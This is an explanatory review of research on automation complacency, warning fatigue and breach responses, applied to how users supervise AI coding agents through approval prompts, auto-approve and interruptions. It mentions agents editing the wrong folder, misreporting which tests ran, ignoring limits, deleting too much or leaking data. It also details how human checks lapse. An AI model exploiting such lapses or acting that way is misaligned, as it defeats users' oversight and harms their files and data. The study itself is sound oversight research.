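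In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen no failure were no more likely to accept the aid's wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. The researchers had expected people to check less the longer the aid was right, because each correct diagnosis raises trust and skipping a check does no harm while the aid is right. Such a decline may take more than two hours to appear, or students may keep checking because they know they are in an experiment.

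The experiment also showed that people can miss a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the information they need to catch it. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. An agent user can likewise scroll through an entire diff without taking in the line that contains the error.

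### Does the lesson spread to other kinds of failure?

Someone who has seen an automated aid fail in one way may not expect it to fail in others. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an earlier experiment from the same research group, in which trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that failures were possible. However, they did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was reporting no fault, so they were no better prepared for a fault it failed to report.

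Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse case with 24 students and a similar simulation. During training, the aid failed to report two faults to half of the students, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. The others were only told that failures might occur. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| What the researchers measured | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only heard a warning |
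|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% in both groups | About 74% in both groups |

The second missed fault came only three faults after the first. By then the students who had only been warned had experienced a missed alarm themselves, and they did nearly as well as the others. But the wrong diagnosis came immediately after the second missed fault, and about three quarters of the students still accepted it. Each group had about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large.

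Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable in principle for operators to judge each function of a machine separately and trust it as much as it deserves. They also note that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another.

On this evidence, a user who catches an agent editing the wrong folder will probably watch which folders it changes, but may still believe its reports of which tests it ran. That would be reasonable if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. But the same language model usually chooses an agent's actions and writes its reports, so one kind of failure may be better evidence about the other than it would be in a machine with separate alarm and diagnosis functions.

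### People who give up on an algorithm

People who see a machine err may also stop using it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for 10 more students.

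The model was more accurate, and participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on it, compared with $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3 among people who had seen no forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they too were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

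People were more forgiving of human errors. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not make them significantly less likely to rely on themselves. In the fourth study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it.

However, the model's forecasts of student performance were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so people saw repeated errors rather than a rare mishap. They had also read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, which may have led those who never saw it perform to expect too much. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified, but switching to an even less accurate forecaster was a mistake.

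The studies measured which forecaster people chose, not how well they supervised one. Participants had to use either the model or their own judgement for all 10 students, and could not correct the model's forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Agent users can usually edit the result, narrow the task or stop the agent partway through, so a mishap may be less likely to drive them away than these five studies suggest. But users who can correct an agent won't necessarily examine its work, and the chance to make a small change could leave them comfortable with work they have barely read.

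### People who follow a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found almost the opposite in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. While they were inside the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

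All 26 participants who made a choice followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide people badly. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that another two never left the room. The result is more surprising because people leaving a building usually prefer the entrance they know, even when another exit is closer.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures with small groups. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some volunteers did begin to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

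Since everyone followed the robot, the experiment could not detect a weaker effect of the earlier failure, such as greater unease or a readiness to turn back. The volunteers may also have suspected that a university would not lead them into a real fire. But they didn't treat the robot's bad performance a few minutes earlier as a reason to ignore its directions.

### Why the results differ

Another study by some of the same researchers, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), helps explain the difference. Participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, and before each attempt they could choose to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the other, participants had to imagine a real emergency and would "survive" only if they got out within a minute.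 The robot led some people straight to the exit, but took others on a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

| Situation | Alternative to the machine | What people did after it performed badly |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting for a bonus | Their own or another person's forecasts | Most bet on the human |
| Maze with a bonus | Searching alone | 70% used the robot again, against 83% after good guidance |
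| Maze with a simulated emergency | Searching alone | About half used the robot again, against 97% after good guidance |
| Building with real smoke | A marked exit they had already used | Everyone who left the room followed the robot |

In the maze, a threat to "survival" made people more likely to stop using a robot that had failed, but nobody in the building stopped using theirs. This suggests that danger alone didn't determine how people reacted, because the smoke should then have made them at least as wary as the simulated emergency did.

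How people were given the choice may matter more. In the forecasting and maze studies, the researchers paused to ask people whether they wanted the machine's help. In the building, the robot was already lit up and pointing when the door opened, and the volunteers had to decide at once whether to ignore it. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Engadget reports that some volunteers said they had followed it because of the sign on its side.

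A good alternative was evidently not enough, because the volunteers in the building had the best one and didn't use it. People under pressure may also need to be reminded that the alternative exists. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because no experiment has varied the pressure, the form of the choice and the alternative separately.

Agent users face both kinds of choice. After a mishap, a user deciding whether to give an agent the next project has time to compare that option with doing the work alone. The same user may also be halfway through a task, an hour before a deadline, when the agent asks to run its next command. That choice is more like the smoky hallway, because approving lets the work continue, while refusing means finding another way. A user could therefore tell colleagues that they no longer trust the agent and still approve what it proposes.

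Similarly, in the maze experiment, when only a bonus was at stake, trust in a robot that had performed badly fell by 53%, yet most people used it again. Some thought that poor guidance was better than none or that the robot would do better next time, and others were curious. Six had not realised that it had performed badly. In the spacecraft experiment, trust recovered while checking stayed high. Together, these results are a good reason not to use trust ratings as a measure of vigilance.

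### A month of driver assistance

Partly automated cars show what happens over weeks of real use. These systems steer within a lane and keep a distance from other vehicles, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, notes that the systems have trouble with many common road features. People who use them regularly are therefore likely to encounter small errors that they can correct by steering.

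The drivers in that study became less watchful. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Once they were used to the system, their chance of letting go of the wheel completely was over 12 times what it was in manual driving.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later month-long study of three groups of drivers using Pilot Assist. All three groups were more distracted when using the system than when driving unaided, and some drivers became more distracted as they grew comfortable with it. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that this group may have driven a great deal in conditions the system handled well. If so, these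 drivers might have relaxed early because they saw little go wrong.

Neither study recorded how drivers responded to each error, so neither can show whether errors briefly made them more alert. A driver might watch closely for a mile after the car drifts and still be less attentive at the end of the month than at the start. At most, the studies show that any errors these drivers encountered did not keep them attentive.

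This looks inconsistent with the spacecraft experiment, in which people kept checking for two hours after one failure, but the conditions differed. The spacecraft participants had orders to cross-check and only a few faults to handle, and a wrong diagnosis left them with a red light and extra work. Drivers choose how closely to watch over hours of mostly uneventful travel, and they can correct a slight drift in a second. They may come to see the drift as normal for the car, like the steady failures in the flight simulator. Agent users resemble the drivers in most of these respects, particularly when they can undo a mishap with one command.

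Cars also issue reminders to drivers who stop paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied 14 people who had never used partial automation while they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. It reports that many Autopilot users quickly mastered the timing of the reminders. Its president, David Harkey, warned against teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". These drivers still noticed the reminders, unlike habituated users, but had learned to do the minimum needed to stop them. An agent user may similarly learn that clicking "approve" keeps the work moving.

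What drivers learn also depends on what happens when they step in. Some systems switch off when the driver tries to steer, while others let the driver share the steering. Drivers used to the kind that switches off are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a difficult situation, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). An AI agent that abandons its whole task whenever its user interrupts might discourage interruptions in the same way, though nobody has shown this in users of agents.

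### Is "complacency" a fair description?

One objection to the concept of complacency is that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was careless. A person with several tasks and a reliable machine should check the machine only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a failure that happens between checks. If the missed failure is the only evidence of complacency, calling the person complacent doesn't explain why they missed it.

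Bahner and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring checks before the failure occurs. Drawing on work by Neville Moray, they count how many of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis each person opened. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, people who later accepted its wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the necessary readings, compared with 89% for those who later rejected it. Complacency measured this way therefore predicted who would make the error.

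That standard still describes how much checking a person would need to be certain, rather than how much is worth doing. A student who opened half of the readings to check an aid that had never been wrong might sensibly have been saving time for the other tasks. But the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check, so the student was still departing from instructions. People using AI agents often have no such instructions, and whether light checking is a mistake depends on the risk and the effort checking takes.

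Another objection is that the word blames the person for a badly designed job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well. Agents generate plans, tool calls and results faster than people can review them, and users often can't find out why an agent changed course. Someone who misses a mishap under these conditions may have been trying hard to catch it.

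Parasuraman and Manzey's account partly answers this objection, since it attributes complacency to how people divide their attention and not to laziness. It also fits the finding that experts are affected. But the laboratory tasks made checking easier than many agents do. Seeing the aid fail gave the students a reason to check, and they could do so easily because they had spent hours learning to find faults by hand and every reading they needed was one click away.

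Mitchell and colleagues add that this ability can decline as people use automation. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the current situation. A programmer who has let an agent write most of a project may respond to a mishap by reading every later diff, and still miss what is wrong because they no longer know the code well.

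## How have consumers reacted to software faults, warnings and data breaches?

People who disliked one software update have refused later ones, including security fixes. Users have heeded most browser warnings about dangerous websites but paid less attention to warnings they saw often. Many did nothing after hackers stole their personal data from a company. Most of this evidence comes from people using their own computers and phones, whereas participants in the automation experiments mostly supervised a machine that a researcher had given them.

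### Refusing updates after a bad one

*Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) interviewed 37 Windows users, all graduate students without a technical background. The interviewers described situations such as having many urgent updates to install, then asked participants what they would do and whether anything similar had happened to them.

Many participants complained about version 11 of iTunes, Apple's media player, which removed a navigation bar that had always been on the left. They had installed the update without knowing it would change the layout, and some became wary of iTunes updates generally. One participant, who could no longer manage an old iPod after an update, began refusing all of them.

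None of the participants connected iTunes with security. But iTunes displayed web pages in its store, and in older versions a malicious link could use this feature to install software on the user's computer. Version 10.7 had fixed 163 security holes, most of them in the part that displayed web pages. Anyone who refused every iTunes update to avoid another redesign would also miss fixes like these.

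These users had correctly learned that an iTunes update might rearrange the screen. Refusing updates protected them from that but exposed them to a greater danger, which they didn't know the updates addressed. Vaniea and colleagues suggest separating security fixes from other changes, but add that this would help only if users could tell the two apart.

A few participants judged updates individually. Some had learned to check blogs and forums before installing an update, and one put off the new iTunes until she was ready to get used to it. But reading about every update takes more time than refusing it with one click.

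Other participants avoided updates without having had a bad experience. Java, a program that other software needs to run, had four updates in six weeks in early 2013, mainly to fix serious security problems. People who didn't know what Java was for found the update requests irritating, and one deleted it. Others didn't update Adobe Reader because it still opened their files. Bad experiences are only one reason people skip updates, and the interviews can't show how often they are the reason.

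The interviews also can't show which updates were missing from anyone's computer. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared what 37 Windows users said with their computers' logs. It found that 28 misunderstood what was happening on their computers, and more than half could not manage them as they intended. Someone who claims to refuse updates may have a computer that installs them automatically. There is good evidence that a bad update can make people want to avoid later ones, but weak evidence on how often they succeed and for how long.

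### After the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Few customers left CrowdStrike. That autumn the company told investors that its gross retention rate was about 97%, meaning that the customers it lost over the previous year had accounted for about 3% of its subscription revenue. It had offered customers extra products and flexible terms to persuade them to stay.

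These customers were mostly organisations, many with long contracts, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is difficult and risky. Their decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of whether they became more careful. How they handled later updates would be better evidence. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to let customers choose when and where to install the kind of update that had failed. A cautious customer could try each update on a few computers first, but the rest would then wait longer for protection against new attacks. The iTunes users faced a similar dilemma, but a company's technicians are more likely to know what they are giving up by waiting.

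### Which browser warnings do people ignore?

Web browsers warn people before they open a page that may be dangerous. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million of these warnings, shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share data with the browsers' makers. It measured how often users dismissed the warning and went on to the page.

| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
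|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results contradict the common belief, supported by earlier laboratory studies, that people ignore all security warnings. In one of those studies, 80% of participants using an older version of Firefox clicked through an identity warning on their bank's website. But more than 40% of the study's participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

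People were most likely to ignore identity warnings, which was partly reasonable because these warnings were the most often wrong. Nearly all warnings about harmful software and imitation sites were correct, whereas identity warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Earlier research had found such mistakes on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites.

Chrome users clicked through identity warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, a difference that calibration doesn't explain. One likely reason is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. This person would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%, but would see 10 in Chrome and click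 through nine, a rate of 90%.

Part of the gap therefore comes from how the browsers count. But Chrome users also saw more warnings for the same behaviour, so they may have learned to pay less attention to each one. Akhawe and Felt found some support for this within Chrome. Certificates from an issuer the browser didn't recognise caused 56% of identity warnings, and users clicked through these 82% of the time. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users clicked through those 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the more common warning faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

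Akhawe and Felt describe this as consistent with warning fatigue, but it doesn't prove that frequency was the cause. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally before, so it may surprise people more. They also had too few warnings from most users to see whether individuals' responses changed over time.

Requiring an extra click to dismiss a warning did not clearly make users more likely to heed it. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a warning about harmful software, and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then make however many clicks they need. The browsers differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that a second confirmation adds little.

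### How attention to a repeated warning fades

Researchers have to follow the same people to see habituation develop. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study in which the response of the brain's visual areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to a working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day and rated the severity of 40 security warnings, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by shaking or growing as they appeared.

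People's brain responses and eye movements both showed that their attention to the warnings declined over each day. It recovered only partly overnight, so it also declined from one day to the next. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance.

People need less effort to recognise something they have seen before, so a weaker brain response to a warning doesn't necessarily mean that they are ignoring it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to see how people behaved. For three weeks, 102 students visited an online app store each weekday, installed three apps on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

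The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started. The students believed the store had no connection with the researchers and that its apps might be harmful, but the researchers controlled the store and had checked that the apps were safe.

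At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end of the three weeks, this had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

Their statistical model shows how gradual the decline was. For the unchanging warning, the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app began at about 8 to 1, or 89%. Each warning the student had already seen multiplied those odds by *e*^(−0.027), a reduction of less than 3%. Students saw an average of 71 warnings each, including those for harmless apps, so by the end the odds were about

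8 × *e*^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2 to 1, or 54%.

This leaves out the partial recovery after a break but is close to what the researchers observed. A student comparing one day with the next would hardly have noticed a change.

In a survey after the experiment, the students were still concerned about the forbidden permissions, rating their concern at an average of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Anyone who relied on that survey alone would have thought the students were still vigilant.

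Habituation may not be the only cause of the decline. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were not worth heeding. Rejecting an app also meant finding another one to review. But both groups had these reasons to ignore the warnings, and the group with changing warnings still rejected 21 percentage points more of the forbidden apps at the end, which is good evidence that a loss of attention matters. The 11-point fall in that group could have come from habituation, experience or impatience.

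### What people did after the Equifax breach

In a 2017 data breach, hackers stole Equifax's data on more than 146 million people. Equifax is one of the three main American credit bureaus, which compile records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. The stolen data included social security numbers, which thieves can use to borrow money in someone else's name.

People could protect themselves with a credit freeze, which stops most lenders from seeing their file. According to the website Credit Sesame, only 0.44% of credit reports at TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, had a freeze 10 days after Equifax announced the breach. The share had been almost the same three months earlier.

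Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018), in *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, cite these figures and tried to find out why so few people acted. Of the 24 people they interviewed in early 2018, 20 knew about a breach at a major credit bureau and 19 named identity theft as a possible result, but 14 had taken no protective action.

Seventeen people did not expect the breach to affect them, although it exposed the data of nearly half the US population. Some assumed thieves would pick richer victims. One woman with a good income and high credit scores thought thieves would go after someone like her son, whose score was also high.

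Many also didn't know what to do. Only three participants could correctly describe a fraud alert, a free notice that tells lenders to check an applicant's identity more carefully. Half thought that a credit freeze meant freezing a credit card. A freeze typically cost $5 to $10 at each of the three credit bureaus, and the same again to lift. Only one participant had paid to freeze their credit at all three after the breach.

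Six participants felt reassured because nothing bad had happened to them since. Agent users make the same weak inference from a short record without disasters. The participants' inference is even weaker, because a social security number is hard to replace and a thief can still use it years later.

### A breach at a dating site

Turjeman and Feinberg's *When the Data Are Out* measured how much people changed their behaviour after a data breach and for how long, which interviews can't do. It used the activity records of a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, whose users' details hackers had stolen. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) reports that the study covered 43,000 paying male users in the United States.

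The breach involved every user, so there was no unaffected comparison group. Turjeman and Feinberg instead compared users with men who had joined earlier and had reached the same stage of membership before the breach. For example, if a man was 10 weeks into his membership when the news broke, they could compare his behavior with that of earlier members in their tenth week. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of users who did each thing.

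| Activity | First week after the news | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

The response was small for a breach that could end a marriage. Its size is uncertain because one alternative method gave a fall in searches of 7.4 points by the third week, though the researchers consider that method's estimates exaggerated. The direction of each main change was the same under every method.

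How long the response lasted is less clear. The abstract of *When the Data Are Out* mentions hints that life was returning to normal by the third week. The rush to delete photos had ended by then, but people can delete a photo only once. Messages had recovered slightly, while searches were still as far below normal as in the second week. The figures end with the third week, so they don't show whether the men who cut back returned to their old habits.

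Married men reacted more strongly than single men, as one would expect if people respond to what they could lose. Men who kept their photos private reacted less. According to Michigan News, the researchers suggested that these men may not have realised hackers could take private photos too. If so, a setting that protected them from other users also made them feel safe from hackers.

The hackers already had the data, and a man who stopped searching could not get it back, so staying on the site was also less careless than it may look. People immediately deleted photos, which was a more direct attempt to limit the damage.

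### Is there such a thing as breach fatigue?

Many people attribute this weak response to breach fatigue, the idea that consumers have heard about so many breaches that they no longer react. Claims Journal's *Data Breach Fatigue Detrimental to Cybercrime Prevention* (2018) quotes Rui Chen, a researcher at Iowa State University, as saying that after a breach consumers are "not motivated to take any corrective or protective action".

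Fatigue implies that people respond less to their tenth breach than to their first. Industry research that Chen relied on found that many consumers don't change their passwords after a breach, but this doesn't show that they ever did. People might do nothing even after their first breach because of the cost, because they don't know the remedies, or because they believe thieves will choose someone else.

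The interviews by Zou and colleagues contain some evidence against fatigue. Most of the participants who had credit freezes, fraud alerts or paid monitoring had set them up before the Equifax breach, after earlier breaches for which companies had offered free protection. All three who understood fraud alerts had learned about them this way. Earlier breaches had left these people better protected, so they may have done little after the Equifax breach partly because they had less left to do. Only a handful of people were in this position, but their cases show why researchers need to know what precautions someone already has before calling them fatigued.

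Helplessness is another explanation, since Americans cannot opt out of the credit bureaus' data collection the way they can stop using a shop they distrust. Nine of the 24 participants said they trusted Equifax less, but this made little practical difference because Equifax would keep collecting their data.

Many customers return after a data breach even when they can leave. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes research in which more than half of customers returned after making some changes, while a third returned without even changing their passwords. The researchers acknowledge that the reason customers return isn't clear, but suggest fatigue as a likely one.

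These explanations call for different remedies. People who are tired of notices may need fewer of them, but people put off by the price of a credit freeze need a cheaper one, and people who feel helpless need a measure that works. The evidence for cost and ignorance is more direct than the evidence for fatigue, because participants described both and behaved accordingly. Fatigue may still be real, but a low response to a single breach does not establish it.

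### What carries over to AI agents

Agent users have fewer excuses for doing nothing than victims of a data breach. Victims don't see a breach happen and often can't tell whether anyone has used their data. The programmer in the payments case could see which file the agent had changed, restore it and repeat the instruction without paying anyone. Breach studies therefore probably underestimate how readily people respond to a visible agent mishap. They are a better guide when an agent leaks a password or a client's records, because the user may never see the harm and can't undo it.

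But people can still draw the wrong lesson from a mishap that is visible and affects them personally. The iTunes users knew exactly what had gone wrong, and they refused the updates that would have protected them. An agent user might likewise stay on an old version that lacks a security fix after an update makes the agent clumsier at editing. Someone annoyed by needless requests for confirmation might turn on auto-approve for everything, including deletions.

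Agent mishaps also differ because they usually begin with the user's own instruction. A user whose agent deletes too much may have asked it to "clean up", whereas iTunes users hadn't asked for the navigation bar to move. The agent's user might blame the wording and write a more precise request next time. This would help if the agent had misunderstood, but not much if it tends to ignore clear limits. The studies of updates and breaches can't show how often users wrongly blame their wording, because the users in them had given no instruction they could blame.

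Browser and app warnings are the closest match to an agent's permission prompts, since both interrupt people during a task. The app-store experiment suggests that varying a prompt's appearance could slow the decline in users' attention. But if nearly every prompt concerns a harmless action, users will also learn that reading them seldom matters, even if the colours or symbols change.

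## Do people check agents less as they gain experience with them?

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. They also seem to look less closely at the approval prompts they still get. It is harder to say whether they check less overall, because some watch the agent as it works instead.

### More auto-approve, more interruptions

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic examined how people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 supervised it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

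Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every step can reject a bad one before it happens, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is necessary. If this interpretation is right, users check agents later as they gain experience, but don't necessarily check them less.

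These figures are also consistent with a loss of vigilance. Experienced users may have stopped following what the agent does and may interrupt it only when a problem is obvious. They would then interrupt more often than beginners, who deal with problems when the agent asks for approval. But they would also miss many bad steps that someone who read the approval prompts carefully would have refused.

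The switch to auto-approve probably does not account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that users interrupt a fixed share of turns, *a*, when they approve each step and another fixed share, *b*, on auto-approve, however experienced they are. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns,

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 5% and 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 9%,

which gives *a* = 1% and *b* = 21%. Users on auto-approve would have to interrupt 21 times as often as the others. It is more likely that experienced users also interrupt more for other reasons, and Anthropic suggests that they may be taking on harder tasks.

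The least and most experienced users on the curve may also differ in other ways. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before Anthropic published the study averaged about five a day, and users that heavy may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Others may have turned it on only once they discovered the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

Some of the decline in checking may be a reasonable response to agents needing less correction. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

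### What an interruption shows

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common.

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying | 7% |
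| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason suggests the user was following the substance of the work, and even that group includes both errors the user spotted and information the user had forgotten to give. A user can notice that an agent is stuck without reading its output. Overreach has no category of its own, so users could interrupt more often without catching more of it.

In a separate set of Claude Code logs, Baumann and colleagues also found that the interruption rate held steady while users delegated much more. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked. Over the eight months of the study, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. The study tracked these figures by date rather than by each user's experience, so they don't contradict Anthropic's.

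Code from those heavily delegated sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when users and agents wrote the code together. Users interrupted the agent at similar rates in both kinds of session, so the interruptions evidently didn't prevent the extra flaws.

Counting interruptions also misses people who check without interrupting. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, programmers who fixed an error that the automatic tests had missed took 10.8 minutes and spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 5.8 minutes and 43% for those who did not fix it.

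Experience with agents was unrelated to whether people fixed these errors. Skill in the programming language mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience in either direction, but it doesn't support the idea that regular users can safely check less because they have learned where agents go wrong.

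### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97%. But they accepted only 61% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

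An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and a user who never read anything would approve 100%, so it is hard to tell the two apart by their overall approval rates.

The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but few people have a preference between two ways of listing the files in a folder. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they still object when an agent offers them a real choice in a form they can judge.

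Zhong and colleagues point out that many permission prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. Prompts that told the user too little contributed to the file misuse in 31 of the 290 reports they collected. Even an attentive user might have approved those actions.

In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues say such users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Someone who makes that choice may be well aware of the danger, unlike a user whose attention has faded without their noticing.

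Users can also permanently allow a kind of command, so the agent never asks about it again. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that allowed almost as much. A typical rule of the second kind lets the agent run any Python program, which could do nearly anything to the user's files. Use of these rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

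At some point, 62% of users had also turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. For the rest, the setting can stay in place after the mood that led them to choose it has passed. Attention to warnings partly recovered overnight in the laboratory, but a user who has turned off a prompt will not see it the next morning, even if they are more alert by then.

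### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic paid for an experiment to test whether people would refuse a request that they plainly should refuse. An outside research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they worked in an environment that existed only for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

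Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not decline over the session.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from habituation. If it took 50 prompts, the odds of refusing changed by a factor of

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 0.26,

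or a loss of about 2.7% per prompt. That happens to match the rate at which students stopped rejecting forbidden apps in the app-store experiment. The agreement may be partly luck, because "early" and "50 or more" are loose categories.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. It doesn't track any one person's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If the testers who worked through 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, they might have done badly even if the command had come at the start.

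The decline also explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. They may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work. They also had little reason to care, since the files weren't theirs and a mistake wouldn't hurt them. As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, people may have felt safe because they were in a study. A programmer whose agent is working in their own company's database might read commands more carefully.

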